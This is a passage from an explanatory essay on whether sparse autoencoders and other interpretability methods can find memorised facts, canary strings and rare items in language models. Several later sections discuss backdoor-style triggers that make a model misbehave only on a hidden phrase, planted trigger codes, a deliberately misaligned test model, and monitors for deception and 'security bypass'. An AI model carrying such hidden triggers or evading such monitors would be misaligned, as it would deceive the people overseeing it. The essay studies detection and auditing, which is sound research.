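In real dictionaries, B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and about half in a typical case. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in size, with the lower percentages mainly in the first and last few layers. These dictionaries therefore seem to mostly fail to learn whole regions of the activation space.

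The part of the error that B can't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was also about the same. The predictable part shrank. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that features that don't yet have a latent are mostly in the predictable part, and that larger dictionaries may not fix the rest.

Further tests gave modest support to this view. The team trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. But putting either part back improved the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size. Choosing the active latents with a better algorithm reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed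 the unpredictable part.

On this account, if the model has a direction for a canary string but the autoencoder has no latent for it, the missing latent would be more likely to show up in the predictable part. The measurements can't confirm this, because the team used about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, which would almost certainly not include a particular rare string. Also, if there are more missing features than dimensions, their directions overlap, so a single matrix B can't keep them all apart and will fit the common ones best.

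Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones. If a small dictionary does badly on a piece of ordinary text, it is therefore reasonable to guess that a larger one will too. A rare item such as a canary string could be an exception, since its error might drop sharply once a dictionary is large enough to give it a latent.

### Traces of training data in the error

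There is now some direct evidence that the reconstruction error contains traces of memorisation. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, asks whether a dictionary preserves evidence that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the reconstruction and the error, and trained a separate detector on each to distinguish fine-tuning documents from others.

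In controlled experiments on Pythia, memorised text was harder to detect from the autoencoder's reconstruction than from the original activation, and the reconstruction error contained much of the missing signal. Detection also worked better from the error than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder tested, which covered six model families. Document length, vocabulary and activation size did not explain the difference. Someone who suppresses latents to hide private training data may therefore leave the evidence in the error.

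This fits the idea that dictionaries lose memorised details, but there are several possible explanations. A dictionary trained before a model is fine-tuned cannot learn any directions that fine-tuning adds, so the loss might reflect when the dictionary was trained more than the nature of memorised text. It is also unclear whether the signal lies in the predictable part of the error, where missing features would be more likely to show up, or in the rest.

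Detecting membership is also much easier than recovering a string. Like the "known" latent for names, a detector gives at most one bit per document, whereas the string in the worked example contains 48 bits. The detector could succeed by picking up a general sign of familiarity that is the same for every document in the fine-tuning data, which would not reveal which document the model was processing or what came next. A document might even leave a clear sign of this kind when the model cannot reproduce a single line of it.

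## Do other methods explain memorised content better?

At a minimum, a method might detect that a model has memorised an item. It might also remove the item, trace it to its source in the training data, or explain how the model retrieves it. Several methods do one of these things better than a sparse autoencoder, but none seems to have done all four for a single item.

| Method | Detect | Remove | Trace to source | Explain the lookup |
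| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature-based weight editing | in bulk | in bulk | no | no |
| Parameter decomposition | untested | untested | no | its aim, but untested |
| Training-data attribution | no | no | yes | no |
| Natural language autoencoders | perhaps by theme | no | by suggesting where to look | no |
| Explicit lookup memories | show which entry a phrase uses | untested | no | partly, by design |

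### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised content in a model's weights instead of its activations. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. Earlier studies had found unusually sharp curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the relevant weights can stop the model from recognising them.

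Each memorised example is sharp in a different direction, so averaged over many examples, these directions have lower curvature than the directions that many examples share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction used for grammar has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples. Another direction, used only to recite one string, has a curvature of 100 on that string and zero on everything else. Its average is 0.1, a tenth of the average for grammar.

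A full table of curvatures would have as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs only the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which show how the loss would respond to a change there:

```
A = average of a aᵀ,  with main directions v_j of strength μ_j
G = average of g gᵀ,  with main directions u_i of strength λ_i

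W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ
curvature of component u_i v_jᵀ ≈ λ_i μ_j
```

Each component is an outer product, like the stored pairs in an associative memory. It responds to direction v_j in the input and writes direction u_i to the output. Its average curvature is low if activations rarely extend far along v_j, or if the loss hardly depends on u_i.

Merullo and colleagues edited the model by keeping just enough of the highest-curvature components to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, then deleting the rest. If the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. A 60% target would keep only the first component, which has 72% of the total.

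The decomposition used about 20 million tokens of training text, without labels for which passages the model had memorised, but the team used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The separation was also only partial. At one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text than to memorised text.

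### What the edit removed

The main edit changed three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers. One test gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48. Another checked whether it produced the last eight tokens of historical quotations. The table compares exact recitation, as well as perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text.

| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
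| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off from examples of memorised text. It worked well on passages like those examples but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both kinds of text without a list of quotations to remove, but it also made ordinary prediction noticeably worse, by about 0.26 bits per token.

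This result may not depend on curvature. The singular-value edit, which deletes the weakest components of each matrix without using any text, did about as well on this model. On a smaller OLMo-2 model, the curvature edit was better on quotations, leaving 27.7% of them intact compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

An image classifier gave a cleaner test, because the team had trained it with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of these images given their memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently kept a general ability to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. Farné and colleagues' model of rules and exceptions works in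 a similar way.

Language models also have abilities between pure recitation and pure reasoning. Merullo and colleagues measured how much of the original score OLMo-2 7B kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths | 66–74% |
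| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The loss in arithmetic was sometimes limited to the calculation itself. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The team can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation uses specialised directions that few other tasks need, so low average curvature doesn't prove memorisation.

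Accuracy on factual questions fell most for rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% of its original level for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. The frequency ranking was rough because it came from an earlier OLMo model, and it compared types of fact rather than individual people. The result still suggests that the edit would damage recall of the county judge's date of birth before recall of Michael Jordan's sport.

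None of this identifies a component for the judge or for a canary string. Merullo and colleagues studied memorisation in aggregate, and the mathematics gives little reason to expect one component per item. When many directions have nearly the same low curvature, K-FAC selects among them almost arbitrarily, so a single component can easily mix parts of many memories. The edit also may not erase memories completely. When the team varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model could still reproduce doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The team also expects that memories could resurface after further training.

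### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition also works on weights, but aims to find components that each do something recognisable. The components have to add up to the network's weights, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this version took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Their own version could handle slightly larger and more complex networks.

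In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of components, each an outer product, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. A second network estimates which components the model needs at each token. Training then weakens or removes the other components in whichever combination changes the model's output most, and penalises that change.

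The earlier two-by-two associative memory shows why parameter decomposition could suit memorised facts. Its matrix was the sum of three outer products, one each for Jordan's sport, the judge's birth month and the next character of the canary string. The link between the judge and "March" could have its own component, though an autoencoder trained on activations would miss it. With these numbers, each key still returns the right answer if any combination of the other two components are removed, wholly or partly. The three facts would therefore pass the removal test, at least when judged by the answers.

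The removal test also rules out a decomposition that would match every output without showing how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a "giant lookup table" in which each training example has its own component, built to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. It would fail the test because its components would interfere with one another when several were present. In the two-by-two memory, however, one component per fact passes because the matrix stores the facts that way. So parameter decomposition might be able to distinguish a model's own lookup table from one introduced by the method, which an autoencoder's reconstruction loss can't do.

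Rare items would still be a problem, because the method learns from a sample of text. If a canary string never appears in the sample, nothing shows that the weights storing it are needed. Those weights could end up in the remainder that the method adds so that its components sum to the model's weights, much as a missing feature ends up in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data, or decomposing only the change in weights from fine-tuning. Either could focus the method on canary strings.

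No published work appears to test parameter decomposition on a network known to have memorised random labels or strings. The main examples in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* are gendered pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. The decomposition also only partly passes its own test, which searches for the most damaging ways to remove components the method had classed as unnecessary. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions had shifted by 0.83, measured by KL divergence. After 320 steps, the shift was 40.2, so removing these components could still drastically change the output.

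### Finding the training text responsible

Training-data attribution asks why a model gives an answer, in the sense of which training examples taught it to. It doesn't explain how the model computes the answer. One well-known approach, influence functions, estimates how much extra weight on a training example z would reduce the loss on a query q:

```
influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

The two gradients, written ∇L, measure how the loss on each example responds to changes in the weights. H is the curvature of the average training loss, and approximations like K-FAC make it practical to use in large models. TracIn, which Muhamed and colleagues used to choose training text for their autoencoders, is a simpler, related method that leaves out H.

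Dividing by curvature gives the most weight to directions that are flat on average. In the example with invented numbers, a gradient along the string's own direction would count ten times as much as a gradient of the same size along the grammar direction. If memories mostly use flat directions, as Merullo and colleagues found, influence functions should be well suited to tracing them.

If a canary string appears in 1,000 documents, each document can have little influence on its own because removing any one would make almost no difference, even though the model would never have learned the string without them. For an exact string, a plain text search is simpler and more reliable if the investigator has the training data. Merullo and colleagues could collect memorised passages from OLMo-2 because its training data is public, but outsiders can't search the data behind Gemini 3 Pro.

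Attribution could be more useful for the county judge, whose date of birth might appear in differently worded documents. But even perfect attribution would only identify those documents, not which weights hold the date or how the model retrieves it from the judge's name.

### Describing activations in words

An autoencoder's dictionary is fixed after training, so it can't name something it has no latent for. English can in principle describe anything, including a particular string of digits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied this idea in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original.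 On three Claude models, the reconstructions kept 60–80% of the variation between activations.

The descriptions are more accurate about themes than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but included a source that the passage never mentioned. For a canary string, a description such as "an identifier from a benchmark file" would therefore be more believable than one that gave particular digits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, but this may help less with a random string, because each token has a different next character.

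In one experiment that does involve planted content, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fabricated Oxford study of biases in reward models. They then trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not mention the study. Some of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions still named the study. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that these were known reward-model biases.

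This is an advantage for planted knowledge, but the study had a subject, a place and many related claims, whereas a random identifier has only its characters. The model that writes the descriptions also began as a copy of the one that had learned about the study, so it might have produced the name from its own weights when the activation held only a general hint. With a canary string, the copy might likewise output digits that the activation did not contain.

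*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing beyond the input text. If a memorised string is already in the prompt, a description that includes it may therefore only be repeating the prompt. A fair test would have to ask for a memorised character before it appeared in the text.

Even an accurate description might not explain the recall. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description "tenth character of the BIG-bench string" could identify the activation without explaining how the model finds the next character. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that their method can't show what algorithm a model uses.

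The descriptions can still help investigators trace a behaviour to training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The investigators suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

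No published test seems to have used these descriptions on memorised strings. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions revealed things like a blog author's age, the period of a book, or a secret word that a model had learned to withhold. With long training, the descriptions became less informative about historical period, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with whatever helps reconstruction more. Both the descriptions and sparse autoencoders could lose rare identifiers in this way.

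The closest test of arbitrary content uses a method that writes examples instead of descriptions. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model.

The method was tested on 48 small additions to a model's weights, each of which made the model produce certain words after a trigger. In 32 cases the trigger was a theme, such as Norway or violins, and in 16 it was an arbitrary three-digit code. Given the direction that detects the trigger, the method identified the theme in 69% of samples but never the code. Searching ordinary text for strong activations identified the theme in 49% of samples and the code in 5%.

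The additions for the codes did work, responding to 95.3% of new prompts containing the right code, 0.1% of other codes and 4.5% of codes chosen as near misses. So a direction can pick out an arbitrary item quite precisely even when a method for putting directions into words misses it completely. A canary string has many more characters, so it would presumably be even harder to put into words.

### Building a lookup table into the model

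Developers can build a lookup table into a network instead of searching for one in an ordinary network. A design called Engram gives a language model a large table of learned vectors. At each token, a fixed hash function turns the last two or three tokens into table positions, and the model adds a version of the vectors stored there to its residual stream. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *FactorEngram* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already uses Engram.

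The position depends only on the tokens, so anyone with the model can work out which entries "Michael Jordan" uses. The same is true of the county judge's name, so even a very rare name has entries. An experimenter could change those entries and see which facts the model loses.

However, different phrases can share an entry. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and a table of 250,000 entries for pairs. That makes about 4,100 possible pairs per entry, though most never occur in real text. Using several hash functions with different collisions can make the combination of entries more distinctive, but changing one entry could still affect unrelated phrases.

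The vectors in the table also need interpreting. Yang and colleagues replace each stored vector with a set of mostly small weights on a shared dictionary, so related phrases can share parts. The idea comes partly from work on sparse autoencoders. Their experiments measured prediction, benchmark scores and retrieval from long texts, but not whether people could interpret the entries.

A short key may also fail to identify a position in a random string. In the earlier example with one hexadecimal digit per token, the last three digits could not reliably identify a position among a thousand memorised strings, but five could. A table with three-token keys could not complete such a string by itself, although it might if each token covered several digits. The rest of the network can still store facts in its ordinary weights, so the model may have memorised an item even if the table entry is empty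 or uninformative.

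## What would failure mean for sparse autoencoders as a general tool?

Chan's doubt about canary strings was part of a wider worry. He thought memorisation was a big part of the reason to be pessimistic about explaining neural networks completely, because even very large ones do some of it, and he doubted that sparse autoencoders would solve the problem. His worry suggests an argument against the method as a whole:

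1. A general tool for interpreting language models must account for whatever a model computes.
2. Language models memorise a great deal.
3. Sparse autoencoders miss memorised items.
4. Sparse autoencoders are therefore not a general tool.

Each premise sounds reasonable by itself, but its plausibility depends on what it means to recover a memorised item.

### Does the argument work?

If recovering an item means having a dedicated latent for it, sparse autoencoders probably miss most memorised items. Famous people have latents, but Anthropic's frequency curves suggest that rare items usually don't. Nobody seems to have tested this on obscure people or random strings. However, it isn't clear why a general tool would need dedicated latents. A combination of latents can specify an item, and a missing latent counts against the dictionary only if the model represents the item with its own direction.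 Nobody knows how many memorised items have their own direction.

A less strict test requires only that the information survive in some combination of latents. This is a fair demand on a general tool, because a reconstruction that loses information the model uses leaves out part of what the model computes. The test also covers more memorised material, since the information that identifies a particular judge or string has to pass through the model's activations whether or not it has its own direction. There is little evidence that autoencoders fail this test, although detectors of fine-tuning data work less well on reconstructions than on the original activations, so something is lost. No published experiment seems to have checked whether a model can still recite a canary string when it runs on a reconstruction.

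If recovering a memorised fact means explaining how the model looks it up, sparse autoencoders miss every such fact, because a dictionary describes activations and the lookup is in the weights. But a dictionary also doesn't explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The failure would then show only that autoencoders need help from other methods to explain any computation, whether or not it involves memorisation.

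The argument is a serious threat only if reconstructions lose memorised information, and that claim has the least direct evidence. The threat also depends on how much of a model's behaviour relies on pure memorisation. Nanda and colleagues expected Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts, but shortcuts can account for some of what looks like recall. A reader of their posts suggested that models might also use something like mnemonics. For example, a person could remember that "VA==" stands for the letter T in base64 encoding by linking "VA==" to value added tax (VAT), and the tax to T. If models do this, some arbitrary facts would pass through ordinary concepts that a dictionary might cover. The reader offered no evidence, and such tricks would be hard to apply to a long random string.

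### Can researchers leave the lookup unexplained?

A tool can be general without being complete. Completely reverse-engineering a model, however, requires an account of every memorised fact. Nanda and colleagues took their failure as meaningful evidence against that goal, but they thought partial reverse-engineering could still be useful. They planned to explain as much of the model as possible, look closely at the parts that matter most, and leave many smaller parts as components with known outputs and unexplained workings. The layers that look up Jordan's sport would be one such component, and researchers would study how later layers use the result.

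They had reasons to think this would lose little. Pythia's early layers are largely insensitive to the text before an athlete's name, so looking up facts seems to be the only thing those MLPs can be doing. The possible inputs are also limited to the names of known people and things. Without such a limit, the approach would explain nothing, because one could call an entire language model a lookup table from texts to next tokens.

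This plan suits canary strings less well. Huang and colleagues report that Pythia's recall of memorised passages depended mostly on middle-layer representations spread over several tokens. Researchers would therefore have no small group of early layers to set aside, and the unexplained component could include much of the model.

Chan answered his own worry by hoping that no "interesting" thinking depends largely on uninterpretable memorisation. For any dangerous ability, researchers might then recognise the circuits that build on facts, even if they couldn't explain how the model retrieves those facts or list them all. He compared this to an older hope in AI safety, that a system's top-level reasoning will continue to explain most of what it does. The example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its explicit search through possible moves and its training by self-play explain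 most of its performance, although its neural networks are hard to interpret.

Chan's hope is plausible for abilities such as planning or deception, which can draw on many facts without depending on any one of them. It is less plausible when a single memorised item determines which circuit runs. If a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one specific phrase, researchers could understand the circuits for both behaviours and still not know when the model will switch between them.

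### What a good score can leave out

Nanda and colleagues noticed a difficulty with their own advice. If nobody understands the lookup, it is hard to verify that researchers have found all the facts it adds to the activations. Their answer was to supply only the known facts, run the model on representative text, and measure how much of its performance returns:

```
loss recovered = (loss with no facts − loss with known facts)
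                 / (loss with no facts − loss of the full model)
```

Suppose the loss is 5 bits per token with no facts, 3.02 with the known facts and 3 for the full model. The score is then 99%. The remaining 0.02 bits per token limits how much can be missing, but it adds up to 20 million bits over a billion tokens. If losing a memorised 32-digit string adds 128 bits, more than 150,000 such strings could be missing, each occurring once in the billion tokens.

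Even a perfect score would not show that a sparse autoencoder captures every rare fact. If an item never occurs in a billion tokens of representative text, we can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than three times per billion tokens, assuming its occurrences are independent. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could still encounter it almost 3,000 times a day. Representative text also doesn't show how often someone will type a rare phrase on purpose. The score limits how much the missing facts matter on average, but this is often the wrong measure for safety, because one rare failure can matter a lot.

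Nanda later wrote in the comments under the posts that the project had been a good idea to try, but that its results were "fairly negative" and it had taken much longer than it should have. He had mostly concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. The project had also helped turn him away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which he thought had benefited his later research. He trusted its circuit analysis more than most other studies of factual recall, though he admitted he was biased, and noted that little work had built on it. The team had not trained any autoencoders, so his verdict is about the difficulty of explaining a lookup, not about what a dictionary would have found.

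### Autoencoders also struggle with common concepts

A failure on one-off facts would be easier to excuse if sparse autoencoders did well on everything else, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. The team trained the probes on one set of requests and jailbreaks and tested them on another.

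The researchers expected probes that used only a few latents to do best on the new jailbreaks, because they would have less chance to pick up accidental clues. Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Probes using five or more latents came close on familiar kinds of request but were worse on new ones.

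Some of the information was missing from the reconstruction itself. When the team trained the linear probe on reconstructions instead of activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chats reduced the drop on new requests to 0.039. Harmful intent is not a one-off concept, so rarity can't be the only reason that useful information goes missing.

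Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma doesn't represent it as a single concept. A missing latent for the county judge would be ambiguous in the same way. Because of this experiment and other negative results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, but they did not rule out returning to it and still expected autoencoders to help explore puzzling behaviour.

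Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. This is a good reason not to treat the probing result as proof that the dictionary was incomplete. The objection applies less to the loss in the reconstructions, which the team measured separately.

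Marks also agreed with a commenter that autoencoders are more like clustering methods than a way to discover the model's true directions. That would explain why they miss one-off facts, because clustering groups things that recur. Marks thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough version should already be useful.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers on 113 tasks, including deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Even a perfect result on the basketball task would not show that an autoencoder can tell one player from another.

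Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's work with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish latents with similar themes. Latents for two county judges in the same state would presumably be even harder to tell apart.

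The dictionaries that autoencoders learn may even be unnecessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are its natural units. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function when their activation is positive and one when it is negative. If he is right, an autoencoder's failure would show little about whether researchers can understand the model by other means.

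Memorised facts would remain difficult because obscure names probably have to share neurons. Cammarata reports that when an image network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader concepts, so one neuron handles many kinds of car. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A short description of that neuron could easily leave out the tornadoes.

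### Which uses depend on one-off facts?

The consequences of missing memorised items vary a great deal from one use to another.

| Use | Does it depend on one-off content? | What the autoencoder would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring for common concepts | Hardly | A reliable latent for each concept |
| Discovering unknown concepts | Only if the unknown thing is rare | A latent for a pattern that recurs |
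| Finding a rare trigger in advance | Yes | Text that contains the trigger |
| Deleting one person's data | Yes | A way to find every trace of the data |
| Listing all a model knows or might do | Yes | Coverage of every item, and a way to check it |

**Monitoring.** A monitor for deception needs to detect deception, but it doesn't need to identify which fact the model is lying about. This is close to how Anthropic uses autoencoders now. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, covers monitoring activations across many training transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, the autoencoder's latents included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These are broad concepts that can occur in many conversations.

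Autoencoders also face the most competition on common concepts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. But a probe needs labelled examples, and Marks sees the main value of interpretability in cases where nobody can collect examples that separate the unwanted thinking from everything else. His example is distinguishing a model that reports what it takes to be true from one that reports what it expects a person to believe. One person who replied to him doubted that such cases would arise often if the same effort went into creating the data.

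Some newer designs focus even less on single items. In June 2026 Anthropic described autoencoders as a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over a whole conversation turn. Something present at only one token of a 500-token turn would contribute 1/500 of its strength to the average, so this design seems better suited to themes than to identifiers.

**Discovering unknown concepts.** Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results mostly come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting it or steering towards it. Simple methods do well on these tasks. For instance, a classifier can use the full activation, while an autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. The positive results come from tasks where the researcher is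 looking for concepts they don't already know. For example, an autoencoder can help find which concepts in thousands of news headlines predict clicks.

An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know beforehand would matter. For example, Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data through a latent for question marks. Only the harmless requests contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an autoencoder, which makes the example weaker evidence for the method, but it still shows how discovery works.

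This defence doesn't extend to one-off facts. A concept that occurs in only one headline can't reveal a pattern in clicks, and an autoencoder would be unlikely to learn it. Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary, trained on speeches in the US Congress, that had a latent for "a person named Katie or Kathryn". This latent could show that speeches mentioning someone with either name differ from other speeches, but not which person was responsible for the difference.

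**Finding a rare trigger.** Someone could train a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Until then, the link between the phrase and the behaviour may exist only in the weights, like the judge's birth month in the associative memory. A dictionary trained on ordinary text has no examples from which to learn a latent for the phrase. Testers might find latents for the unwanted behaviour, but those latents needn't fire on any prompt the testers try. Once someone uses the phrase, the behaviour may involve common concepts such as "avoiding suspicion", which a monitor could detect. Autoencoders are therefore more promising for detecting the behaviour during use than for finding the trigger beforehand.

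Other methods have had some success at investigating models with planted problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. An arbitrary trigger would probably be harder to find, since the inversion method that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested never identified a three-digit code.

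Investigators deleting private data already know what they want to remove, so an autoencoder's advantage in discovery doesn't help them. If the dictionary has no latent for the person, they can only suppress broader latents, which damages the model's recall of facts about other people. If it has one, suppressing it changes an activation at one point in the model but leaves the weights unchanged. Evidence of the data may also remain in the reconstruction error.

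Editing the weights directly still leaves the problem of verifying that a fact is gone. A reader of the DeepMind posts proposed training a model further to change the sport it associates with one athlete, then observing which weights moved. A reply pointed out that this training may add a stronger fact that overrides the old one, or a new fact in another layer that cancels it. In either case, the model would answer as if the old fact had been removed. So when a model stops revealing personal data, that isn't enough to show the data has been deleted.

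Marks uses the term "enumerative safety" for the hope that researchers could check a model exhaustively by understanding all its parts. He thinks people who held this hope have good reason to feel let down by autoencoders. Memorised content makes the list of parts extremely long, and there is no agreed way to know when it is complete. Anthropic believed its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, but Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic did not precisely define a complete set.

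A list of what a model might do could be much shorter than a list of what it knows, because one ability can operate on many facts. Chan's hope depends on the shorter list being enough. That list would still have to include any behaviour that depends on a single memorised item, and those are the behaviours a dictionary trained on ordinary text is most likely to miss.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work included monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigating a known incident is easier in one respect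 than auditing for unknown triggers, because investigators already have the text that led to the incident and can study the model's activations on it, however rare that text is.
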